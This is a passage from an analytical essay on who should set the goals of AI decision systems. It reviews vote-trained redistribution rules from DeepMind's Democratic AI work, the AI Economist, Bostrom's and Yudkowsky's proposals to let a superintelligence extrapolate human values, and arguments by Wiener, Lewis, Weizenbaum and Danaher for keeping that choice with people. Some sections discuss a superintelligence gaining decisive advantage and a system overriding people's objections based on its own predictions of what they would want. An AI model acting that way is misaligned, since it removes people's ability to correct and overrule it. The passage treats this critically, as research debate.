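Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule did worst where inequality was greatest, winning 43.5% of the vote. The published tests are one-tailed and check only whether the learned rule won, so they cannot show whether this loss was real or due to chance. The learned rule did best where everybody had 10 coins, a condition in which there is no inequality to correct and the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical. Excluding that condition, it won 711 of 1,396 votes against the liberal egalitarian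 rule, or 50.9%. (Including it, the preprint's counts give 53.8%, slightly below the published 54.5%.) So the search found a rule that people clearly prefer to two well-known principles, but on how to share between rich and poor, it roughly tied with the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers already had.

Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the learned rule won 62.4% of the votes. The referees tended to give stingy rich players more than the rule did, and they gave poor players too little for generous contributions. But they had practised on only three full games and one short one, while the rule had been trained on about ten million simulated games, so the result shows that the rule beats ordinary people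 with brief training. The liberal egalitarian rule is a stronger example of what human thought can produce, and with the same endowments the learned rule won only 51.8% of the votes against it.

### The learned rule and the rich player

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but players who give less than about half get almost nothing back. This threshold punishes free riders and gives the rich player a reason to contribute that the liberal egalitarian rule lacks. When endowments were equal, the learned rule paid out extra for contributions. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest in their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*, that this helped players discover sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

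The rule is fairly easy to understand because the researchers gave the designer no memory. Its decisions depend only on the current round, so a simple chart can show how the rich player's share varies with what everyone gives. A designer with memory might have won more votes by tracking each player's record, but it would have been harder to explain and stored personal histories.

To test whether the human data mattered, the team trained a second designer on "rational players". These simulated players knew the redistribution rule exactly, adjusted their contributions to raise their own immediate return, and voted by the same formula as before. The second designer learned to pay mostly the three poor players and neglect the rich one, which looks like a good way to win three votes out of four. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everybody ended up with less. In the vote, 57.2%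 preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. Both designers were trained to win votes, so the difference came from how well each could predict people's reactions. A tuner built to maximise popularity can still produce an unpopular rule if its model of the population is poor.

### A score chosen by researchers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a project from Salesforce and Harvard, is a useful comparison because its designers chose the goals themselves. They simulated a small economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, while a planner sets income tax rates and divides the revenue equally. The agents learn to increase their own income after tax while limiting their labour, and the planner learns to increase social welfare. The researchers defined welfare either as productivity multiplied by equality or as an average of the agents' utilities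 weighted towards low earners.

The earlier paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), found that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% compared with a free market and reduced productivity by 11%. The chosen score multiplies equality by productivity, so the result counts as a 31% improvement (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Someone who cared only about productivity would call it a loss. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original study's tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and rose to 80% for people on lower incomes, and they think few voters would accept such rates. The score did not penalise such a policy, and the agents had no vote on it. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against applying their results to real economies, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its learned policies for policymaking.

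### Elections without a rival

Democratic AI still relied on researchers to supply a strong opponent for training. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *HCMD-zero*. They started with a random redistribution rule and had groups play two games under it with the same endowments, so any difference between the games came from how people played. Players voted for the game they preferred, and a model learned their preferences from those votes. The tuner then trained a new rule to beat copies of itself in simulated elections, new groups played under that rule, and the cycle repeated.

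The rule stopped improving after seven cycles. It closely resembled the Democratic AI rule, including the threshold for contributions, although it was trained on 1,242 games instead of 4,809. This makes it less likely that the threshold was a side effect of training against one particular rival. However, both studies used the same game and came from the same laboratory. The new rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, with p < 0.06, which just misses the usual standard of 0.05. Tacchetti and colleagues later described the new rule simply as more popular than strong human baselines, which is a stronger claim than that result supports.

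The method also requires people to live under bad rules while the search is running. In an online game, this cost about $40,000 and did no harm. A government could hardly begin with a random tax system. Balaguer and colleagues say their method suits only situations where people can safely experiment with unfinished policies. They suggest starting from simulated data or ruling out harmful policies in advance, but the second option means deciding what counts as harm before anyone has voted.

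### Choices the vote did not remove

Koster and colleagues write that their approach frees researchers from choosing a "domain-specific objective". They didn't have to set a weight for equality, but they still decided whose votes to collect, how to count them, and how to predict them. Each of these choices affects the resulting rule.

The designer maximised the number of votes and counted every vote equally, so a rule that three players slightly preferred and the fourth detested would get three votes out of four. The voters were users of two crowdsourcing platforms in the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers recorded no personal information, so nobody can check how well these people represent even those two countries. The game also gave the voters their wealth. People who had worked for their 10 coins might be less willing to see a rule discount them.

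The voting formula gives the designer a reason to favour poor players beyond their greater numbers. One extra coin adds 0.5 to the relative payout of a player with an endowment of 2, but only 0.1 for a player with 10. When the vote is close, one coin therefore shifts a poor player's vote as far as five coins shift a rich player's. The formula came from human data, and Koster and colleagues obtained similar rules when they changed its slope of 1.4, but that check did not vary the predictor. In their later experiments, relative payout was the only measure that predicted votes against all four rival rules, but the plain number of coins paid out was the statistically stronger predictor against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. A formula that used plain payouts would have removed the additional reason to favour poor players.

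It is also unclear whether the votes expressed values. In a survey after the vote, which referee players said would make them better off was by far the best predictor of their choice. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, though not entirely, self-interested. The learned rule is therefore a compromise among mostly self-interested voters. That can be a good basis for a policy, but we can't infer from it what the same people would consider fair if they were choosing for strangers.

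### Popularity and welfare

Several members of the team have since gone back to choosing the objective themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a planner lends resources from a common pool to four players, who decide how much to return. Returned resources grow by 40%, and the game ends if the pool is empty. They trained a planner to maximise the total amount the players took home. It produced a surplus about 150% greater than the best of the simple rules it was compared with. It also left less inequality than that rule, although equality was not part of its objective. It stopped lending to players who returned nothing, but soon resumed.

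The researchers then studied this planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The simple rule sustained the pool equally well, and players liked it better. Optimising only the total that players took home would have given no reason to choose it over the planner. This is good evidence for asking people, since their votes revealed a difference that the welfare measure did not. People also refined a strategy that the machine had found, which reverses the usual division of labour.

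Votes have a different role in *LLM Economist* (2025), where a language model instructed to maximise social welfare sets tax rates for simulated workers. In one version, the workers vote at the end of each year on whether to keep the model or replace it with a challenger, after both have written campaign platforms. This is closer to a real election because voters judge a government instead of a formula, and a government can win votes through persuasion as well as performance. The workers are also language models, so their approval shows only how simulated voters respond.

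### Majorities and minorities

A method that maximises votes can neglect anyone whose vote it does not need. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority" but reply that it is less of a problem in their game, because they chose endowments to resemble real incomes, where the disadvantaged outnumber the rich. On DeepMind's website, they say they made sure the better-endowed players were the minority. This makes the game an easy case, because the outvoted player held 10 of the group's 16 coins in the most unequal condition and could protect themselves by withholding them. The designer trained on rational players did not account for this and lost votes.

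A poor minority has much less protection. Suppose three players have 10 coins and one has 2, and all of them contribute everything, so that the fund reaches 51.2. The liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 12.8. The libertarian rule pays 16 to each rich player and 3.2 to the poor one, so it wins by three votes to one if people vote for their own payout. Under a third rule that pays the poor player nothing, that player would stop contributing and the fund would fall to 48. The three rich players would still get 16 each, so optimising only for their votes would not rule this out.

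As a remedy, Koster and colleagues suggest adding terms to the objective, much as many countries protect minorities by law. The preprint mentions hard constraints and protection for specific groups but recommends neither. These measures would probably work, but somebody would have to choose the groups and the level of protection. A majority vote cannot be trusted with that choice, since the protections are meant to restrain the majority. Either the designers must again choose the values, or a constitution or legislature must do it for them. Tacchetti and colleagues propose better sampling of the people affected and more sophisticated voting rules. Social choice theory studies how to combine many preferences into one decision, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies it to the collective control of AI.

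### Voters who know they are training the system

The lottery after each vote gave players no reason to vote dishonestly, because every vote for a rule raised its chance of selection by a quarter. They could still have gained by playing dishonestly if they expected to live under the next version of the rule. A rich player who knew that the tuner learned from recorded games might refuse to contribute until the payout improved. The virtual players would copy this refusal, and the tuner would learn to treat rich players generously. The experiment was largely safe from this because the researchers tried to stop anyone from taking part twice, but taxpayers would live under the rule that their behaviour had helped to train. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that neither the learned rules nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand such tactics.

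### Whether votes are enough for democracy

Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government", in which machines set policy without people. They present Democratic AI as a research method for developing policies and leave elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any of them. This distinction is sound but could be hard to maintain. A representative may find it harder to reject a formula that has beaten its rivals in thousands of votes than one from a team of analysts, because its supporters can claim popular backing, even if the voters were strangers playing for a few pounds.

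Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the method's name. They call the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and argue, drawing on several theories of democracy, that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. Joseph Schumpeter held that voters choose leaders, who then have to govern. Robert Dahl stressed the organised groups that bring neglected interests into politics. In the deliberative tradition of Jürgen Habermas, people exchange reasons and may change their minds. Sætra and colleagues fear that the label could make technocratic rule look democratic, and that power would pass to the companies with the data and computing capacity to run such systems.

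The objection about leadership has limited force if elected leaders would use the tool. The objection about deliberation is harder to answer because it concerns the score itself. Tuning a system to win votes takes people's preferences as given, but those preferences are partly what a discussion is about. Tacchetti and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership, and they hope that language models will help people reach agreement by talking. The investment game had no stage for discussion. With one, the players might have asked why chance should give one of them five times as much as the others, but they could vote only on how to divide the fund.

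## The case for handing over the choice of ends as well

Supporters of the third position, indirect normativity, would have people specify a procedure and let a more capable system use it to work out the ends. They think a vote is too weak a basis for the goals of a very powerful system, because it records what people want at the time, including wants that rest on mistakes. They also distrust any list of values that designers could write, since designers have the blind spots of their own time.

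The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses handing the choice of ends to an AI in his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter on choosing values, gives two reasons for it: if a superintelligent system gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, the values its builders installed would shape humanity's future, and "we may not know what we truly want".

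Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. His book adds a principle of epistemic deference, which EA Forum's short reference entry *Principle of epistemic deference* describes as deferring to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true. The condition in the 2006 paper matters because a better thinker is more likely to be right about factual questions, such as how many lives a policy will save. But if ethics is partly a matter of choosing what to care about, there may be no fact for the better thinker to find.

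Moral rightness, one of the procedures Bostrom considers, depends heavily on there being moral facts. As Haggstrom (2014) explains in a commentary on Bostrom's book, it relies on a superintelligence working out what is right, which people have not managed to do. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from human wishes instead. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* while at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that if there is a moral truth, CEV would still reflect it, because an argument that would convince every open-minded person would also convince the people whose views the system predicts.

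### From a wish to a volition

In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but frustrate his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

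CEV extends this reasoning to everyone alive. The system would estimate what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in one another's company. It would leave out desires that the people who hold them would not want counted. Yudkowsky imagines a detailed model of each person that would predict their views after gaining new knowledge, a year of reflection, or fifty more years of growing up. The predictions need not be exact. For example, it might be enough for the system to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposal.

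He uses three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if there were none. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes immediately, so the distance is short, but he might need years of education and argument before the decision about Steve seemed obvious. At the greatest distance, the person would find the result incomprehensible.

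Yudkowsky warns people against overriding each other's choices based on what a wiser version of the person would want, because they predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept that decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a system powerful enough to grant any wish, because granting a mistaken wish could kill someone. The exception is safe only if the system predicts people much better than a politician does. That would be hard to check, since the prediction concerns a wiser version of the person who may never exist.

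### When people disagree

"Coherent" refers to agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people. This is not a simple majority, and Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions are too chaotic, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

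Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting agreement are mostly informal. He argues that more knowledge would settle some disputes, because they rest on factual errors. He also argues that hostile groups' wishes to harm each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. But two well-informed people who are free of hatred could still disagree about whether liberty matters more than equality. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, and says the designers must not force an answer in that case.

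Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or might rewrite the procedure to leave the 20% out. CEV does not exclude either result. This is the problem of the outvoted minority again, with predicted people in place of voters. He refuses to solve it by adding a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong and because he thinks imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. His guess that most people do want to become better rests on intuition, and he calls it "worthless reasoning".

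### Who could say no

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers would keep a limited veto. They could abandon the project at any time before the final launch, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. They might also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try another definition of what humanity wants, and Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He thinks that going through sixteen would suggest they were looking for an outcome they liked.

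He is also uneasy about the judge, because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to someone from 1800. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Rejecting every shocking outcome would therefore block moral progress, but a judge who had learned to distrust their own shock would have trouble recognising a disaster.

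Ordinary people get no veto. Their objections count as evidence about their volition, but the system may conclude that they would later regret those objections. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over gradually, as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but the system's predictions would determine when that had happened. After the launch, the procedure and any successor it produced would hold tuning authority.

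### Is a procedure easier to specify?

Yudkowsky's main argument against writing values down is that any list leaves things out. He imagines human psychology as a sum of drives, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ..., with hundreds of terms. If there were 245 drives and designers copied only the first ten, even perfectly, a powerful system would disregard the other 235. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. The evolved constitution that never mentioned honesty had a small version of this fault. A procedure that refers the system to human minds includes all the drives without anyone having to list them. Tarleton (2010) similarly argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that programming in any particular moral theory would raise philosophical and ethical difficulties that a system for discovering our considered goals could avoid.

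Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) compares less favourably with direct specification once someone has to build it. The instruction to find out what people would want if they knew more fits in one sentence, but Yudkowsky thinks that ordinary programming could never implement it and that only a generally intelligent AI could learn to do it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the difficulty of implementation and the possibility that human values do not converge among the proposal's main problems. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem. If he is right, direct specification might be good enough, and there would be less reason to accept the risks of extrapolation.

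The procedure also contains value judgements. The designers have to decide whose volition counts, and Yudkowsky starts with the humans alive at the time. The result could later give chimpanzees a say, but chimpanzees would have no part in that decision. He also rejects a system that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old infant may have nothing in its mind that points towards becoming an adult, so extrapolating the infant alone might produce something no parent would recognise. More generally, he argues that a collective procedure can later give power to individuals, but an individual one could never return that power to the collective. He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion.

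Someone must also choose which improvements to people the system should imagine. Asking what people would want if they were wiser requires a definition of wisdom, so Yudkowsky suggests first asking how people would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then using their definition in the next round. This puts knowledge and speed ahead of kindness, experience or religious faith, and someone from a tradition that prizes those qualities might reasonably ask why.

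Finally, the extrapolation has to stop at some point. Suppose the system predicts that after a year of reflection 60% of people would accept keeping chimpanzees in cages, but after fifty years only 20% would. The number of years then determines what happens to the chimpanzees, much as the weight w determined which patient received treatment.

### Correcting the starting point

Defenders can grant all this and reply that the first version only has to be good enough to find a better one. Yudkowsky calls it an *initial dynamic*. The programmers build a procedure, P₀, and use it to work out which procedure humanity would want. The result, P₁, replaces P₀ and is applied to the same question, and this continues until a procedure selects itself. The final version might not extrapolate anybody's wishes and could instead be a legislature or a constitution. This process offers a way to find mistakes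 the programmers made, and a fixed list of values has nothing comparable.

The reply works well only when a large majority would recognise the mistake. Suppose P₀ can change its own rules only if 80% of extrapolated people agree, and 70% would prefer a simple majority. The change fails and the 80% rule stays. If the programmers had started with a simple majority, the 30% who preferred the stricter rule could not have changed that either. Each rule would stay in place under its own standard, so the programmers' first choice is permanent. If 90% had preferred a simple majority, either starting rule would have led to it.

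Yudkowsky noticed this kind of inertia two days after writing the essay and added a correction. He had confused how the first procedure should work with what sort of world would be pleasant to live in, and his rules for balancing agreement and opposition belonged mainly to the second question. He now wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the first procedure entirely, without a compromise. He kept the basic idea of CEV, though he allowed that he might scrap it within a year, so the LessWrong Wiki overstates the correction when it says he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. Easier rewriting makes it easier to correct the programmers' errors, but it would also make it easier for the unkind 80% in his example to exclude everyone else.

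He does not claim that all reasonable starting points lead to the same place. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes, and he is content if the different endpoints are all good places to live. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the future. The comparison is weak because nobody can foresee how a bird will affect history, whereas programmers can predict some effects of their choices and could choose in their own favour.

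His better argument is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, since they would refuse, just as he would refuse to adopt theirs. But he could advise them not to trust their present opinions, and to extrapolate what they and everyone else in the world would think with more knowledge. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he follows it himself. The argument shows why a procedure might appeal to people who could never agree on a list of values. But it assumes that both sides are uncertain enough to risk an outcome they now oppose. A believer who is sure that scripture already contains the answer has no reason to accept an extrapolation that might end in atheism, however careful they are.

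### Values with an evolutionary history

CEV does not include a scientific account of the human values it starts from. Evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour through natural selection, could provide one. Human values would then be the preferences about outcomes that people share because of evolution, and an AI could study these as it would any other biological trait. This would settle some questions, such as whether the system may kill everyone (it must not), but leave others open, since people with the same evolved intuitions live under very different compromises between personal freedom and social cohesion.

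Evolution fitted people to conditions that have mostly disappeared. They evolved a taste for sugar and fat, and many now eat enough to make themselves ill. Evolutionary theory can explain both the craving and the wish to resist it, but it cannot settle which of them a helpful system should serve. Asking which one people would endorse on reflection leads back to something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Selection also produced ambition, tribal loyalty and the desire to dominate, and a powerful system that copied those would be dangerous. Designers could leave them out, but they would need some standard other than evolution to choose which traits to omit.

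A deeper objection is that a value's evolutionary origin may be a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some philosophers apply the argument only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others apply it to all of morality.

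If the argument did undermine every value, designers could not escape it through indirect normativity. Choosing to have a system follow the true moral theory, rather than their own moral beliefs, is itself a moral judgement, so the argument applies to that choice too. Dale and Saad think such sweeping versions are the least plausible. They stress that debunking arguments in general are extremely controversial, but add that even unsound ones matter, since they can reduce people's confidence in their values and could persuade an AI to change its own.

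Yudkowsky has a partial answer to the debunkers. He agrees that every human value has a physical cause, but says that this does not diminish it. CEV also does not treat people's wishes as evidence of an independent moral truth, so the origin of those wishes cannot show that they have missed such a truth. Dale and Saad point out, however, that evolutionary facts can still matter when morality depends on human attitudes. If reflection with full information, including information about evolution, would lead people to drop the belief that wasting food is always wrong, then a procedure based on informed reflection will drop it too, so "knew more" has to include knowing where one's values came from.

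The same facts could affect the design of the procedure. Designers might exclude people whose preferences come from an evolved hostility to outsiders, or decide that they had excluded someone for a bad reason. Dale and Saad give the example of digital minds. Humans may be biased against them because our ancestors never had digital minds to cooperate with, but that would not show that digital minds matter less. Even beliefs about what makes a procedure fair could be suspect if they spread because they helped groups survive. Designers would have to settle such questions before the first extrapolation, using the judgement they had hoped to improve on.

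Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a bad response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one won't make a dangerous system safe. For instance, a system that learned to discard prejudice against other species might go on to discard people's special concern for friends and family, which also has tribal roots. Their caution fits Yudkowsky's view that a system should be slow to say yes. It fits less well with his hope that extrapolation will expose practices that seem harmless today but that later generations will regard as crimes, because the system would have to move a long way from present opinion to find them.

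### Teaching a system to weigh moral arguments

Dale and Saad also examine how developers might train a system to handle such arguments, and their doubts apply to much of the moral reasoning that indirect normativity would delegate. A system could imitate experts, but they disagree and have not written enough for a large training set. It could also learn from human feedback, which works well when people can judge a performance better than they can give one. In one experiment they cite, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise, from about a thousand human judgements. But people without special training cannot reliably recognise a good response to a debunking argument.

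Developers could also split the work among many copies of an AI. Dale and Saad expect that GPT-4, a leading model when they wrote, could have learned to check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Weighing the premises is harder. It involves ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science together, and there is no accepted way to divide it into separate tasks. Later models reason much better, but developers still need a way to tell a wise moral conclusion from a merely persuasive one.

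For these reasons, Dale and Saad recommend delegating less. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large majority or all of its members agree. In their simple example, three copies of GPT-4 would be set up as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them invented evidence of a discreditable evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was fictional. One vote against would block the killing. Human overseers could veto decisions and update the members when the parliament made mistakes.

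The design relies on members not sharing the same errors, which may be too much to expect of three copies of one model. People also still choose which outlooks are represented. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach loses much of its appeal where waiting is dangerous, as in combat or motorway driving. Waiting can also do harm more slowly, because a rule that requires consensus protects existing arrangements. In the America of 1800, one defender of slavery in such a parliament could have blocked abolition indefinitely, unless someone outside had the authority to replace that member.

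## The case for keeping the choice of ends with people

Supporters of the fourth position would let a tuner search for weights, and some would let it redesign a whole formula, but they want people to decide what counts as a good result. Writers have defended versions of this view for more than eighty years, for reasons that have little in common. Some fear mistakes or a concentration of power, while others think measuring a value damages it. These reasons also rule out different things, so someone can accept one and reject the rest without contradiction.

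### Getting the purpose wrong

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described a checkers program that adjusted its own rule for choosing moves. The program gave weights to features such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights best matched the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that its maker no longer fully controlled it, even though it could consider only the factors its maker had given it.

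Optimising for winning does no harm in checkers, because winning is the aim. But Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military program trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the scoring differed from what the country wanted. People who use a machine too fast to interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An off switch is not enough, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

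This argument rules out giving a fast system an unexamined score and the power to take irreversible actions. It allows people to delegate the weights and the form of the rule, provided they can see the results in time to intervene. The lung formula poses little of this danger because people approved its weights before they took effect.

Wiener warned of a gap between the purpose put into a machine and the purpose people want. That warning gives no reason for people to choose the purpose themselves. If a system could work out what people want better than they can, the warning would favour letting the system choose, which is close to the reasoning behind coherent extrapolated volition. The case for keeping the choice with people needs a further premise, either that no system will know better or that letting one choose would be wrong even if it did.

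In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) objects to Wiener's use of human desires as the standard. Her character Adam always puts himself first. He might still be a narcissist after someone corrected his factual beliefs and his logic, so a machine that matched his desires would not match human values. Chang also doubts that people should always give a machine the purpose they built it for, since a person who wants to be happy does better to pursue friendship and health than happiness itself. Singh and colleagues' foraging experiment supports this second point, because agents rewarded only for eating ended up with almost no food.

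### Who shapes later generations

In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures published in 1943 (e-book, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis worries about planners whose methods work exactly as intended. He argues that human power over nature, such as the aeroplane, the radio and contraception, is also power over other people, including people not yet born, because some people own these inventions and can withhold them from others, and because the inventions can also carry bombs and propaganda. A generation that could decide what its descendants would value would rule all of them, and those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors however good their machines were. Within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would hold the power.

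Educators have always had ambitious plans. Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes. Lewis thinks that obstinate mothers and children defeated most of these plans, and that the educators were in any case subject to the morality they taught. He calls this shared morality the *Tao* and illustrates it with sayings from Egypt, China, Rome and elsewhere. The Conditioners would stand outside it, because they would be deciding what kind of conscience people should have. They could not consult their own sense of duty, because "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They would have only their impulses to guide them, and those come from things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

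Lewis's claim about power is strong and does not depend on his view of morality. It applies whenever a rule shapes the people who will later judge it. A transplant formula hardly does this, but the written principles of an AI system that teaches millions of children might.

Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have no standard is weaker. People who know where their sense of duty came from, and who could remove it from their grandchildren, can still act on it, just as people can keep promises they could safely break. Lewis's answer is that such people have not really left the Tao. He also accepts that morality can develop from within, as a language does when a poet who loves it changes it. But then his argument rules out only choosing a score as if no existing value had any claim on the choice. It does not rule out designers consulting the public, or even extrapolating its wishes.

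The Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* are also human beings. His argument is a reason to stop any small group from fixing the values of later generations, and it implies that a committee with permanent authority to tune decision criteria would be as dangerous as a machine.

### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychologist in conversation. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation that people can program, while choosing takes judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In the hospital example, finding the weight that yields the most years of life is deciding, and making years of life the goal is choosing. Invention & Technology's *Joe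 and Eliza* quotes his complaint that we can count but "are rapidly forgetting how to say what is worth counting and why".

Weizenbaum wanted to reserve more than the choice of score for people. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be "correct", but says that computers ought not to be given such tasks. This rules out a machine applying a rule to a defendant or a psychiatric patient, whoever wrote the rule, so his prohibition is the widest among the arguments here. Later progress in AI does not refute him, because his limit concerns what computers ought to do.

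He then has to explain what is wrong with a correct decision that a machine calculated. According to Just Tech, his reason is that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. This is plausible in a courtroom, where a defendant may reasonably want a judge who understands what it means to lose ten years to prison. It is less convincing for allocating donor lungs, because people tend to feel more compassion for the patient in the room, and a patient 300 miles away depends on someone to give their needs equal weight.

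### Unstated weights are still weights

People who refuse to put numbers on their values still have to trade one value against another. Suppose the hospital drops its formula and asks a committee to decide each case. On Monday, the committee treats patient A from the original example (urgency 0.9, benefit 0.3) ahead of patient B (urgency 0.4, benefit 0.9). The old formula would make the same choice only if w were above about 0.55. On Tuesday, the committee treats patient D (urgency 0.5, benefit 0.7) ahead of patient C (urgency 0.8, benefit 0.5). C's total would be 0.5 + 0.3w and D's would be 0.7 − 0.2w, so the formula would make this choice only if w were below 0.4.

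No single weight is consistent with both decisions. By Monday's standard C should have come first, but C's family can't show this because nobody wrote the standard down. If the hospital had published a weight of 0.6, the family could ask why it was 0.6, and an outside researcher could work out which patients lose from it. Supporters of tuning make the best reply to the case for human judgement when they conclude that a committee without a formula weighs values just as much as a tuner does, but less consistently and with less risk of challenge.

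A defender could say that the committee noticed something the formula leaves out, perhaps that C was likely to recover without the treatment. The two decisions would then be consistent, but the public can know this only if the committee gives its reason and applies it to the next patient like C. The reason can then go into the formula, leaving judgement for cases that nobody foresaw. Chang cites Aristotle's view that no one can list in advance every consideration that might matter to an end, so people need practical wisdom in particular circumstances. That seems right, but it is a better argument for a good appeals procedure than for abolishing the formula.

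The reply weakens Weizenbaum's argument most, because a tired committee that contradicts itself within a day is not exercising the judgement he admired. It has little effect on the other two arguments, because a published purpose can still be wrong, as Wiener feared, and publishing the weights doesn't change who has the power to set them.

### Procedures that citizens cannot follow

The reply also assumes that people can challenge published weights. A patient can challenge a formula with six attributes, but would find it much harder to challenge a neural network with millions of parameters, even if its owner published them all.

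In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher gives the political version of this concern. He uses *algocracy* as a neutral name for governance that relies on computer algorithms to organise data and structure how people interact. He thinks such systems can have many good qualities, but that they threaten people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Danaher separates this threat from the more familiar complaint about secret data collection, because a government could collect data with everybody's consent and still reach its decisions in a way that no human could follow.

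Danaher's argument adapts one that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by experts. Suppose we should judge public decisions by their results, and some group knows best how to get good results. Decisions would then seem more legitimate if that group made them. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. Someone who cares only about results has no reason to object once the algorithm does better. Danaher objects because he thinks legitimacy also depends on the procedure. If only results mattered, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts.

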